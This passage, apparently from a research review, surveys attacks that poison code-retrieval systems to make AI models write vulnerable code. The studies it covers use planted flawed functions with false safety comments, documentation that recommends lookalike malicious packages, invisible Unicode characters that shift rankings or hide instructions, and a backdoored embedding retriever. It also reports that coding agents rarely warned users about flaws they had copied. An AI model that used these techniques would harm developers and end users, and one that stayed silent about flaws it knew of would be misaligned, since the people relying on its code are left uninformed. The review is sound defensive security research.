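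Lin and colleagues conclude that models write more vulnerable code in C++ than in other languages. C++ had clearly higher rates in every setting except the dense retriever with a known request, where the average rates for all four languages were between 45% and 47%. But C++ also had by far the fewest functions, and the judge was least accurate on C++ code. The researchers don't give separate rates by language for the clean database, so it's also unclear whether vulnerable examples do more harm in C++ or whether models write worse C++ in any case.

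Differences between types of flaw were larger. These rates cover only requests for which the retriever returned a vulnerable example:

| Weakness | Attacker knows the request | Attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site request forgery (CWE-352) | 79% | 78% |
| Missing authorization check (CWE-862) | 71% | 56% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 69% | 51% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 62% | 48% |
| Password or key written into the code (CWE-798) | 44% | 38% |
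| Upload of dangerous files (CWE-434) | 36% | 26% |

In cross-site request forgery, a hostile website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user never intended. Web applications often block this in a shared component that handles every request, so a single function may look unprotected even if the whole application is safe. This may partly explain the very high rate. Lin and colleagues instead suggest that models don't understand the weakness well enough.

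Path traversal, the flaw in the log-download example, is also high on the list. A function that doesn't check the file name works as well in ordinary use as one that does, so following such an example produces no error for the model to correct.

### Tests on newer models

The four models in the experiment by Lin and colleagues are from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far better at writing and reviewing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on current models. Its coding agents search the project they are working on, not a retrieval database, but the question is similar because in both cases the model sees existing code with a flaw and then writes related code.

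The researchers also replaced the AI judge with real attacks. They ran each finished program and tried to exploit it, for example by requesting a file outside the permitted folder. A successful attack proves that the flaw exists, so *f* in the formula above is close to zero. These tests can still miss flaws they don't target.

In the first of two experiments, agents using three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3) wrote 96 small web applications in a folder that already contained up to five others, which they did not need for the task. The share of new applications that worked and withstood all attacks was on average 3.4 percentage points lower when the existing applications were vulnerable than when there were none, and 4.4 points higher when they were secure.

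The second experiment used real C and C++ projects and also included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers removed code in which developers had once fixed a memory flaw, and asked agents to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. All five models wrote code that withstood the attack less often when the check was missing, by 25 to 49 percentage points and 35 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's code withstood the attack in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it wasn't.

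This gap is larger than the one that Lin and colleagues measured for much weaker models, but the tests differ. Sun and colleagues used just 20 tasks from five projects, chose only tasks with similar code elsewhere in the project, and checked only that the new code compiled and withstood the known attack. Agents had to study the project to complete the tasks. The first experiment, which found a smaller effect, is probably the better guide to how a retrieved example affects a model that is free to ignore it. Together, the experiments are good evidence that better models still copy flaws from the code they read, and that the effect is much stronger when the new code depends on the old.

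Sun and colleagues found some evidence that models copy specific patterns rather than simply becoming careless around bad code. When the neighbouring applications had flaws that didn't apply to the new one, the agents' scores changed only slightly and in no consistent direction. When the researchers introduced a single type of flaw into the neighbours, the largest increases in the same flaw were for path traversal, cross-site scripting (letting an attacker run code in a visitor's browser) and poorly protected credentials.

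Adding examples also had more effect than in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. When the researchers told agents to follow the style of the existing applications, going from one neighbour to five increased both the harm from vulnerable neighbours and the benefit from secure ones. In the C and C++ projects, the same instruction widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Developers often give instructions like this. Security reminders narrowed the gap but did not close it.

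When asked to review the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 64–76% of cases, depending on the model. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project in about three quarters of their answers. But they rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 6%, and the other three models never did.

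Older models also often failed to warn about vulnerable code from Stack Overflow, the source of most documents in the collection that Wang and colleagues assembled. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave 300 questions containing vulnerable code from the site to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. In one, a programmer asked why extra characters appeared at the end of web addresses. The code also switched off the check that a website is genuine, but all three models explained the extra characters without mentioning this. Depending on the model and the set of questions, the models warned about the vulnerability in only 12.6–40% of cases. They were much less likely to mention flaws in the handling of file names and paths than to mention exposed sensitive information, so a path traversal flaw in a log-download script is the kind they tended to miss.

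A Stack Overflow question usually contains code that its author knows is faulty, and the correction is in an answer further down the page. If the database builder splits the page into separate entries, the retriever can return the faulty code without the correction.

### Examples in other programming languages

A retriever that searches code in several languages may return a Java example for a Python request. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Across Programming Language Silos*, tested how errors in retrieved code carry over between languages, using nearly 14,000 programming tasks in 13 languages. They damaged the retrieved examples by reversing logical conditions, altering branches, adding syntax errors, or changing names and constants, then ran the generated programs against test cases.

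The table gives the share of programs that passed when the examples were in Python, averaged over three models trained on several languages. The figures for damaged examples are averages over the four kinds of damage.

| Examples | Tasks in Python | Tasks in the 12 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 58% |
| Correct | 95% | 66% |
| Damaged | 39% | 53% |

Damaged examples in the same language lowered scores by 56 points compared with correct ones, to 20 points below the scores with no examples. Damaged examples in other languages lowered scores by 13 points, to only about 4 points below the scores with no examples. Java examples gave similar results. A model that has to translate an example can't copy it line by line, which may be why fewer errors end up in its code. Scores with correct examples were very high partly because the database contained a correct solution to every task.

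Reversed conditions did the most harm, and syntax errors the least. A model can easily correct a misspelled command, but it can't infer what the author meant from a reversed condition alone. Missing security checks are also logic errors, so their effect on generated code may be closer to that of reversed conditions than to that of syntax errors.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether programs worked, not whether they were secure, and their models were small and are now old. Programmers are less likely to notice a missing security check than a reversed condition, because the program still passes its tests, whereas a reversed condition usually makes it fail. Whether a flaw can reappear in code in another language depends on its type. A path traversal flaw in Java can reappear in Python almost unchanged, because both languages open files by name. Writing past the end of a block of memory in C has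 no direct equivalent in ordinary Python code, which checks such limits automatically.

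## Code planted by attackers

The vulnerable functions that Lin and colleagues added to their database contained developers' accidental mistakes. An attacker can instead write code with a flaw of their choosing and publish it where database builders collect code.

### How planted code gets collected

The easiest way for an attacker to plant code is to publish a new repository. Anyone can open a GitHub account, and a builder who copies repositories in bulk will take any that pass the filters. An attacker can also clone a well-known project and change one function. The clone keeps the original's names, structure and documentation, so it matches the same requests. The duplicated files in The Stack v2 show that builders already collect many copies without noticing.

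Many builders keep only popular repositories, but an attacker who controls many accounts can easily fake popularity by starring a repository from each one. Account age takes longer to fake.

Contributing to a real project is harder, because a maintainer normally reviews each proposed change. If the change gets through, though, the planted code has the project's good name, and a filter based on reputation will let it in. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, count malicious change requests among the likely routes, along with deliberately flawed code and misleading answers on sites such as Stack Overflow. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who worked on StarCoder.)

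Some documentation is open to changes from anyone. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who edits Wikipedia pages before a builder copies them into a database. Software wikis have the same weakness, as does Context7, which accepts submissions from anyone.

An attacker can also publish a whole dataset. *DRAINCODE* (2026) describes an attacker who alters a collection of code and uploads it to a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. The altered entries make a model write much longer answers, which raises the victim's energy use. The same method would work for planting security flaws, and one upload could reach everyone who reuses the dataset.

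Attackers already plant code in public sources, as they did with npm packages in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack. GlassWorm, another software supply chain attack, used invisible characters, according to alvarograsso's *Reverse CAPTCHA*.

Shai-Hulud 2 targeted people who install packages, not retrieval databases. Gadey and colleagues, Li and colleagues and *DRAINCODE* all assume that a database builder will collect the planted entries, and none documents a real case. It is unknown how often attackers try to plant code in retrieval databases.

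### Two conditions for success

Collection alone achieves nothing. The retriever must select the planted entry for someone's request, and the model must then reproduce the flaw. Gadey and colleagues require both in their attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\mathbb{I}\left[\,p_i\in E_i\ \text{ and }\ y_i\ \text{contains}\ w_i\,\right]$$

*Q* is the set of test requests. For request *i*, *p*ᵢ is the planted entry, *E*ᵢ is the set of entries that the model receives, *y*ᵢ is the program it writes, and *w*ᵢ is the weakness that the attacker chose. 𝕀 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

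Suppose the retriever returns the planted entry for 60 of 100 requests, and 45 of those 60 programs contain the flaw. The attack success rate is then 45%. If the model also writes the flaw in ten programs for which the retriever did not return the entry, the rate is still 45%.

The formula does not show whether the entry caused the flaw, because some of those 45 programs might have contained it anyway. An experiment therefore needs a control in which the model receives clean examples.

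Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the retriever returns a planted entry, regardless of what the model then writes, so their success rates aren't comparable with those of Gadey and colleagues.

### CodePoisonRAG

Gadey and colleagues published CodePoisonRAG in September 2026. Their attacker guesses which tasks programmers will request and plants one entry for each.

Each entry starts as a safe function from ReposVul, the collection of repaired flaws that Lin and colleagues also used. The attacker removes the function's protection but leaves its task unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a Java function for downloading logs checks the file name a visitor supplies before opening the file. The planted version replaces the check with a call that only strips spaces from the ends of the name, so a visitor can reach files outside the log folder. Both versions pass the name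 through a function, so a reader skimming the code could miss the change.

The attacker then adds a misleading comment, such as "All file paths are validated and normalized" for path traversal. Gadey and colleagues expected such comments to bring the entry closer to requests that mention security and to make the model treat the code as safe.

The test database contained 12,053 clean functions and 85 planted entries (0.7% of the total). Of the planted entries, 65 were in Java and 20 in C, and together they covered ten types of weakness. A dense retriever chose candidates, a re-ranker reordered them, and the model received the top three. Each planted entry reached the top three for its request.

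The table shows how many of the generated programs contained the chosen weakness. The column for clean examples comes from a control, run only with Code Llama, in which the researchers added safe functions instead of the planted ones.

| Weakness | Requests | Code Llama, clean examples | Code Llama, planted | Qwen 3.5, planted | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
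| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Running user input as code (CWE-94) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Running user input as a system command (CWE-78) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fetching any address a user supplies (CWE-918) | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rebuilding objects from untrusted data (CWE-502) | 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unchecked input, in C (CWE-20) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
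| Access outside a memory block, in C (CWE-119) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Copying without checking size, in C (CWE-120) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| **All** | **85** | **25** | **79** | **68** | **68** |

With Code Llama, planted entries raised the number of flawed programs from 25 to 79, or from 29% to 93%. This 64-point rise is much larger than the 19 points that Lin and colleagues measured with the same model and one flawed function per request. Much of the gap probably comes from retrieval, since Lin and colleagues' dense retriever returned a vulnerable example for only 38% of requests, whereas Gadey and colleagues' system returned the planted entry every time.

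The 68 successes with each of the other models were not compared with a control, so it is unknown how many of the flaws the entries caused. A few of the Code Llama results also look weaker next to the control. For cross-site scripting, six of the ten programs were flawed even with clean examples.

Without the misleading comments, the attack still succeeded on 77 of the 85 requests, two fewer than with them, which is too small a difference to mean much. A screening tool that looked only for false safety claims would therefore miss entries that work almost as well without them.

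The attacker doesn't need to guess the exact wording of a request. Gadey and colleagues reworded all 85 requests without changing the planted entries. The average similarity between request and entry fell from 0.77 to 0.72, but every entry stayed in the top three, and 78 attacks succeeded.

Another test used 50 requests that the planted entries were not written for. A planted entry was among the top three results for eight of them, and six of the eight programs generated for those requests were flawed. If the retriever had picked entries at random, planted ones would have turned up for about one request in 50. The requests covered the same types of weakness as the planted entries, which probably explains some of the difference. This test had no control, and the rate at which Code Llama wrote flawed programs when given clean examples suggests that about two of the eight might have been flawed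 anyway.

### What limits the result

Each of the 85 main requests described the function that its entry was built from. A real attacker has to guess what someone will request. The attack succeeded on 6 of 50 unrelated requests, which shows how much its effect depends on the match between request and entry. Even those 50 requests went to a database in which one entry in 143 was planted, a far higher share than an attacker could expect in a collection of millions of files.

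A larger database also contains more legitimate entries that compete with planted ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how this competition affects poisoning in systems that answer factual questions. They ran attacks on existing test databases, then on the same databases with more texts containing the correct answers. On the Natural Questions set, one common attack succeeded on 62% of the target questions with the original database, 11% after a medium expansion and 3% after a large one. The attack that remained most successful fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

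These were questions with a single right answer, not programming tasks, but the same thing probably happens with code. If a database has hundreds of decent log-download functions, a planted one is unlikely to rank in the top three. A request about an obscure library may have only one or two matches, so an attacker would have a better chance there.

The three models are small (9 to 16 billion weights), and the researchers switched off any built-in reasoning. Code Llama, the most vulnerable, dates from 2023. Current large models would probably reject more of the entries, although Sun and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that even those models copy flaws from code they depend on.

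An AI judge, GLM-5.1, decided which programs were flawed. Gadey and colleagues also had a second model judge the programs Qwen wrote for the planted entries. The second model flagged all 85 and GLM-5.1 flagged 68, so they disagreed on one in five. The researchers kept GLM-5.1 because it is the larger model and gave more cautious verdicts. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the rise from 29% to 93%, since the same judge assessed both sets of programs.

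The researchers also compared programs using CodeBLEU, which scores the similarity of two programs from 0 to 1. Qwen's programs scored 0.59 against the planted entries but only 0.17 against the safe functions that the entries came from. The two scores would be nearly equal if a planted entry usually differed from its original by one call, as in the log-download example, so most entries must differ by much more. The experiment shows that a purpose-built entry can carry a flaw into new code, but not that changing one line of an existing function is enough.

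Gadey and colleagues also compare their purpose-built entries with the real vulnerable functions that Lin and colleagues used. On the four weaknesses that both groups tested with Code Llama, the purpose-built entries succeeded in 97% of cases and the real functions in 67%. It is plausible that purpose-built entries work better, since they fit the request more closely, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the two groups used different requests and judges.

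### Documentation that recommends a hostile package

A planted entry can do harm without containing a flaw. Most programs import packages, ready-made code that programmers install from public registries such as Python's PyPI. Anyone can register a package, but few people come across a hostile one by chance. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) used planted documentation to make models recommend a hostile package.

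The attacker starts with genuine documentation whose example code imports a popular package, such as the plotting library matplotlib. They add a comment beside the import line that recommends a package with a similar name, claiming it is safer or more stable. They also add a short string of meaningless characters at the end of a line. A search program chooses these characters to bring the document's embedding closer to those of likely requests. The attacker doesn't know the real requests, so the program uses public collections of programming questions and an embedding model on the attacker's computer.

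If the attack works, the model writes a program that imports the attacker's package. When the program stops with an error saying the package is missing, the programmer installs it, and the package can then run its code immediately. A planted path traversal flaw does nothing until someone finds the finished program and exploits it.

The attacker can also plant the documentation first and register the package once models start to recommend it. A builder who checks every package name during indexing would find no malicious code, though a name that isn't in any registry is a warning sign.

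Ye and colleagues filled a database with public code datasets, poisoned the relevant documents and gave each model the top ten results. They held back a fifth of the questions for testing. They counted an attack as successful if the generated program imported the attacker's package. Names marked with an asterisk in the table belong to real malicious packages, and the researchers invented the others.

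| Genuine package | Attacker's package | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | matplotlib_safe | 68% | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| pandas (Python) | pandas_v2 | 36% | 38% | 20% | 23% |
| seaborn (Python) | malware_seaborn | 53% | 47% | 27% | 27% |
| requests (Python) | requstss* | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper (Rust) | rsscraper* | 63% | 67% | 47% | 96% |
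| moment (JavaScript) | tn-moment* | 9% | 12% | 16% | 14% |

Package names that promise a better version mostly worked better than misspellings, which models tend to correct. Even a package with "malware" in its name worked about half the time with the two GPT models. Some of these rates are based on very few test questions. The seaborn rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so that package probably had only 15 questions, and the requests package only eight.

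The headline claim of success rates over 50% for matplotlib and seaborn holds for only some models. For matplotlib, GPT-4o mini was the only commercial model for which the rate exceeded 27%. All the models are from 2025 or earlier.

The claim that the attack works when only 0.01% of the database is poisoned also needs care. In the main test, the researchers poisoned every relevant document that their sample questions turned up. For matplotlib, this was 0.15% of the database, and the planted documents took about seven of the top ten results. The 0.01% figure comes from a separate test with DeepSeek-V3 and is the point where the success rate began to rise.

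The attack's success also depends on the retriever. Ye and colleagues tuned the documents for one embedding model, then tested them with three others, using GPT-4o mini as the generator. For pandas, the success rate fell from 36% to between 1% and 30%. For the machine learning library sklearn, it fell from 45% to 13% with one replacement and to zero with the other two.

A much simpler attack that takes little skill to try also sometimes works. A plain comment recommending the attacker's package on security grounds, with no tuned characters, succeeded in 19% of the matplotlib cases with GPT-4o mini. For scipy, a library for scientific computing, it succeeded in 29% of cases, slightly more than the full attack's 24%.

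### Hidden characters that change the ranking

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks on retrieval systems, uses the term rank manipulation for small changes to a text that raise its rank in a retriever's results. One example is the meaningless strings in ImportSnare, which a careful reader could notice. Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025) used invisible changes in *RAG-Pull*.

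Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters, such as those that adjust the preceding character or join parts of an emoji. Stambolic and colleagues collected 382 that were invisible in common fonts and editors. An embedding model that processes text byte by byte still receives their bytes, so they change the embedding.

To find a useful combination, a program inserts hidden characters at various positions, measures the similarity between the request and the planted code, keeps the versions that score best and recombines them. The attacker must compute similarity scores with the victim's embedding model but doesn't need to know how the model works internally.

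The researchers altered the request, the planted code or both. An attacker could alter a request by running one of the websites that offer to improve people's prompts and adding hidden characters to the text it returns. The planted code was either a short command that downloads and runs a program from the internet or one of four ordinary flawed snippets. The table shows how often the planted code reached the top five results.

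| Planted code | Only the request altered | Only the planted code altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download command, Python | 23% | 17% | 100% |
| Download command, Java | 99.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Four flawed snippets, Python | 2–44% | 2–17% | 100% |

The attack was weak when the attacker could only plant code, because a planted entry doesn't change the similarity between the request and the honest entries. In the toy database described earlier, a planted entry would still have to beat the log-download function's score of 0.96. Changing the request, however, moves it away from all the honest entries at once.

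Even the 17% is a generous estimate. Stambolic and colleagues note that some planted snippets already ranked high for many requests before any hidden characters were added. Each database held only 239 to 424 snippets, so the planted code had few competitors. However, the program searched for only three rounds, and a longer search might do better.

An attacker who altered both the request and the code only had to put the same invisible character throughout both to get the code retrieved, but the model didn't always use it. With one retrieved example, the planted Java command appeared in 84% of the generated programs. This fell to 26% with three examples and 9% with five, because the model could then draw on code that suited the task better. For the planted Python command, the shares were 98%, 51% and 49%.

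A separate test on Java code measured how closely requests matched a safe and a flawed version of the same function. Without hidden characters, the embedding model rated the safe version as closer in about 80% of cases. After the researchers inserted two or three hidden characters into a request, the model rated the flawed version as closer in most cases. A retriever's slight tendency to rank safe code higher is therefore easy to reverse, at least for someone who can alter the request.

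Hidden characters can also carry text. Alvarograsso describes an encoding that uses a block of Unicode called tags, which has an invisible counterpart for each visible character. A sentence written this way looks like empty space to a person, but a model can read it as an instruction. GlassWorm used characters from two other ranges, which Unicode defines as variation selectors, though *Reverse CAPTCHA* calls them Private Use Areas. A filter that removes only the tag characters would miss them.

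According to the review, rule-based filters often fail against rank manipulation because the changes are slight. Hidden characters are an exception because a program can easily find them, even though a person can't. Many embedding models also map them to a single "unknown" symbol, which weakens the attack.

### A tampered retriever

Builders usually download an embedding model from a site such as Hugging Face rather than train their own, and an attacker can publish one there too. Li and colleagues built such a model, called VenomRACG. It works normally unless a request contains a particular common word, such as "file", in which case it ranks any code containing a particular rare word, the trigger, far higher than it should.

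They started from CodeBERT, a public embedding model, and trained it on about 412,000 pairs of Python functions and descriptions. Wherever a description contained the chosen common word, they renamed one variable in the function to the trigger, picking the variable whose renaming changed the function's embedding most. The function's meaning was then less useful for matching it to its description, so training pushed the model to link the common word directly to the trigger.

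The attacker also has to get some flawed code into the database. Li and colleagues took ten vulnerable functions from ReposVul, renamed a variable in each to the trigger and added them to a database of about 22,000 functions, so the planted code made up less than 0.05% of the total. They tested three common words ("given", "file" and "get"), each appearing in 6–8% of requests. The table gives the ranges across the three words and two settings, one where the attacker could see the database and one where they could not.

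| Measure | Untampered retriever | Tampered retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Planted code in the top five | – | 37–51% |
| Planted code in the top ten | – | 51–66% |
| Vulnerable programs, GPT-4o | 18% | 29–41% |
| Vulnerable programs, DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 24–42% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of the planted code. Li and colleagues also tested two older attacks of the same kind, which hardly worked. With one of them, the retriever returned planted code in the top ten for less than 1% of requests containing "get", yet 22% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 8% for the untampered system. The planted functions can't have caused that rise, so the two systems must have differed in some other way. Compared with that older attack, VenomRACG raised the share of vulnerable programs by 4 to 21 percentage points, depending on the word, the setting and the model.

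An ordinary quality test would not reveal the tampering. Li and colleagues tested each retriever on requests without the chosen word. They averaged 1 divided by the rank of the correct function, so a perfect retriever scores 1. The untampered retriever scored 0.61 and the tampered ones scored 0.66–0.67, so a builder who compared them would probably choose a tampered one.

Screening the entries can't catch the tampering, because it is in the model. The ten planted functions contain real flaws, so a good vulnerability scanner might find some of them, but the trigger is just an unusual variable name. Li and colleagues ran KillBadCode, a tool that looks for out-of-place words in code. It removed 55–70% of the planted functions but never flagged a trigger. It also flagged the same words in a clean database, so the removals were accidental.

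Deleting all ten functions would not change the retriever, which would still favour any new entry containing the trigger. Li and colleagues chose trigger words that are rare in ordinary code but common in vulnerable code, so the tampered retriever might also favour vulnerable functions that nobody planted, though they did not test this.

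## Scanning for vulnerable and malicious code

A secret detector looks for a particular kind of string, but the log-download function that Gadey and colleagues planted contains none. To recognise its flaw, a scanner has to work out what the function does with the file name. In simplified form, the safe and planted versions differ in one line:

```java
path = folder + "/" + securityCheck(filename);   // safe version
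path = folder + "/" + filename.trim();           // planted version
```

Both versions then open the file at `path` and send it to the visitor. `securityCheck` keeps the path inside the log folder, but `trim` only strips spaces from the ends of the name, so `../../../etc/passwd` passes through unchanged.

The table shows how six kinds of scanner would probably respond to the planted version. The last column is inferred from how the scanners work, not from tests.

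| Scanner | What it looks for | Planted function |
|---|---|---|
| Malware signatures | Patterns from known malicious files | Missed, because it resembles no known malware |
| Version matching | Exact copies of files that someone later fixed | Missed, because the altered file is new |
| Package check | Unknown or suspicious packages | Missed, because it imports only ordinary ones |
| Hidden-character filter | Invisible Unicode characters | Missed, because it has none |
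| Static analysis | A route from untrusted input to a dangerous operation | Found, if the rules cover both ends of the route |
| Language model review | Anything the model recognises as a flaw | Probably found |

### Malware signatures

A signature is a pattern that identifies a known malicious file, such as a sequence of bytes or a hash of the whole file. An antivirus program compares each file with a list of signatures, which is fast enough to scan a very large collection.

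Lozhkov and colleagues scanned BigCode's The Stack v2 with ClamAV, a free antivirus program. They added unofficial signatures from the publisher SaneSecurity, except those that SaneSecurity considers prone to false alarms. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files (0.009%). IBM also ran ClamAV on the training code for its Granite models but did not report how many files it removed (Mishra, Stallone and colleagues, *Granite Code Models*, 2024).

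Such a low yield doesn't show that the remaining files are clean. Suppose that *m* of a collection's *N* files are malicious, and that the scanner recognises a share *r* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. Then

$$\text{flagged}=r\,m+f\,(N-m)$$

BigCode's scan measured only the number of alarms, which was 59,442. That count could come from a perfect scanner and 59,442 malicious files, from a scanner that recognises 1% of nearly six million malicious files, or entirely from false alarms in a clean collection. A builder can estimate *r*, the share of malicious files that the scanner recognises, by running it on files already known to be malicious.

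There are good reasons to think *r* was well below 1. The SaneSecurity signatures dated from 16 November 2023, so they could not cover malware identified later. BigCode also didn't scan documentation or Stack Overflow posts. ClamAV scans for malware, so files with ordinary security flaws stayed in the dataset, where Jahanshahi and Mockus later found thousands of files with known CVEs.

Using more antivirus products helps, but some malware goes undetected by all of them. VirusTotal is a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. *EMBER2024* (2025), a malware dataset of over 3 million files, includes a set of 6,315 malicious files that none of those products detected at first. We can't use this set to estimate what share of malware the products miss, because it leaves out malware that nobody has recognised.

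ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, is a closer comparison for code databases. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) examined scan results for 67,453 skills. The marketplace had judged 206 of them malicious, and VirusTotal had flagged 150 of those (73%). The true detection rate may be lower, because the verdicts came mostly from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which considered VirusTotal's results.

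### Static analysis

A static analyser examines code without running it. To find injection and path traversal flaws, it follows data from a source, where untrusted input enters, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous if it receives such input. In the planted function, the source is the file name in the visitor's request and the sink is Java's `FileInputStream`, which opens the file. The analyser can report the flaw if it has rules that identify this source and sink, and a rule that `trim` passes its input on without making it safe. It ignores comments, so a comment that falsely claims the code is safe can't hide the flaw.

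The safe version is harder to judge because `securityCheck` is the project's own function and no standard rule covers it. An analyser with the whole project can examine the function's code, but one with only a single entry has to treat all unknown functions the same way. If it treats them as leaving data unchanged, it will flag the safe version as well as the planted one. If it treats them as making data safe, it will pass both a real check and an empty function that an attacker has named `securityCheck`.

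Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* that a lack of rules for a project's own functions was a major cause of missed flaws. CodeQL, a widely used analyser, found 3 of 50 memory leaks in C and C++ projects, and 28 after the researchers specified which functions in each project reserve and release memory. Writing such rules by hand for thousands of repositories isn't practical, but a language model can draft them.

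### Package names and hidden characters

Matching files against version histories, as described earlier, finds old copies of flawed files but not new malicious ones. Two other lightweight checks target particular attacks.

A package check collects the packages that an entry mentions, looks them up in the public registries and flags unregistered names. The builder can also check how old a registered package is, how often it has been downloaded and whether its name closely resembles that of a more popular package. New and little-used packages will cause false alarms, and so will packages whose import name differs from their registered name. For example, Python programmers import `opencv-python` as `cv2`.

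The check must also cover comments and installation commands. A tool that reads only import lines would miss the ImportSnare attack, which puts the malicious package's name in a comment.

A filter for hidden characters needs only a list of the invisible Unicode ranges, which should include variation selectors as well as tag characters. It should run before the embedding model so the characters can't change an entry's ranking. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as joining the parts of an emoji or controlling how letters connect in Persian, so deleting them everywhere can damage text that a program displays. It is better to delete them only outside quoted text and to flag long runs of them anywhere.

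BigCode's filter for encoded data removes files that contain long stretches of written-out character codes, such as `\u0041` repeated many times, but it doesn't look for invisible characters.

### Review by language models

A language model can review code without a list of sources and sinks. It can often infer from the name and context what a function like `securityCheck` is for, and it can notice that a download function has no check. It can also review documentation and pseudocode, which static analysers can't process.

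However, a language model also processes the comments, which in the planted entries falsely describe the code as safe. Most comments in ordinary code are accurate, so people and models both have good reason to rely on them. The false claim is easier to believe because the planted code calls `trim` where the check used to be, and a person skimming the code may mistake that call for the check.

The effect on models is uncertain. The comments made little difference in the experiment by Gadey and colleagues, but those models were writing code, and models looking for flaws may respond differently. A builder can avoid the problem by deleting comments from the copy that the reviewing model receives, which also removes any instructions to the reviewer that an attacker has written in them. However, the model may then raise more false alarms, because some accurate comments explain why code is safe,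 for instance that another function has already checked the file name.

### How many flaws each method finds

Li, Jiang and colleagues tested static analysers and language models on 265 known flaws in real projects. The table shows the results for the 49 path traversal flaws in Java. IRIS is a research tool in which a language model lists a project's sources and sinks, CodeQL searches for routes between them, and the model checks what CodeQL finds. Codex and Claude Code are general coding agents.

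| Tool | Warnings | Flaws found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 2,075 | 6 (12%) | 0.3% |
| SpotBugs | 910 | 16 (33%) | 2% |
| CodeQL | 199 | 16 (33%) | 8% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 305 | 23 (47%) | 8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 63 | 37 (76%) | 59% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 118 | 44 (90%) | 37% |

Across all the Java flaws, the three traditional analysers found 7–15%, Codex found 64% and Claude Code found 82%. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) similarly states that static tools miss over 89% of real-world vulnerabilities. The planted log-download function is probably easier to detect than these flaws, because its source and sink are a few lines apart.

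The agents' scores may be too high because the flaws were already public, so the models' training data could have included them. Li, Jiang and colleagues also ran the tools on recent versions of 24 projects, where memorisation was less likely to help. On the Java projects, 32% of the warnings from Codex were false, compared with 82% for Claude Code and 77% for CodeQL. Codex was also used to classify the warnings as true or false, which could favour its own reports. The researchers checked 621 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 94%.

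*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 500 real flaws from 290 repositories. Each model received a general description of a weakness type, such as path traversal, and could run up to 15 read-only commands to search the repository. It then had to name the files that the developers later changed to fix the flaw. In a second test, the model received the repaired repository, and the correct answer was to report nothing.

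| System | F1 for naming the flawed files | Repaired repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 0.23 | 72% |
| Antares-3B | 0.22 | 97% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.19 | 42% |
| Semgrep | 0.09 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 26% |
| CodeQL | 0.02 | 1% |

For 38% of the flaws, no model named a correct file. Antares-3B, a small model trained for this task, almost matched GPT-5.5 in the first test, but it flagged nearly every repaired repository. Some of these alarms were probably correct, because a repaired repository may contain other flaws of the same type. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 scored poorly partly because its safety training makes it cautious about security tasks. If such a model reports no flaws, a builder could wrongly conclude that the code is safe.

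The limit of 15 commands probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Screening database entries one at a time is easier than the task in either study, because the model doesn't have to find the right file.

Older tests on single functions can also be misleading. *Recall Without Discrimination* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 68% on BigVul, a common benchmark, and 3% on PrimeVul, a more realistic one. BigVul contains many labelling errors. PrimeVul separates training and test examples by date, so a model can't score well by remembering near-copies it saw in training.

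### The PHP flaws

The newest OpenAI model in these two studies is GPT-5.5. Researchers at the security company Calif used a later one, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes this discovery and reports that another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that PHP released emergency patches for both flaws on 21 October 2026, after about two months of coordinated work. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, called the discovery one of AI's most consequential in security so far.

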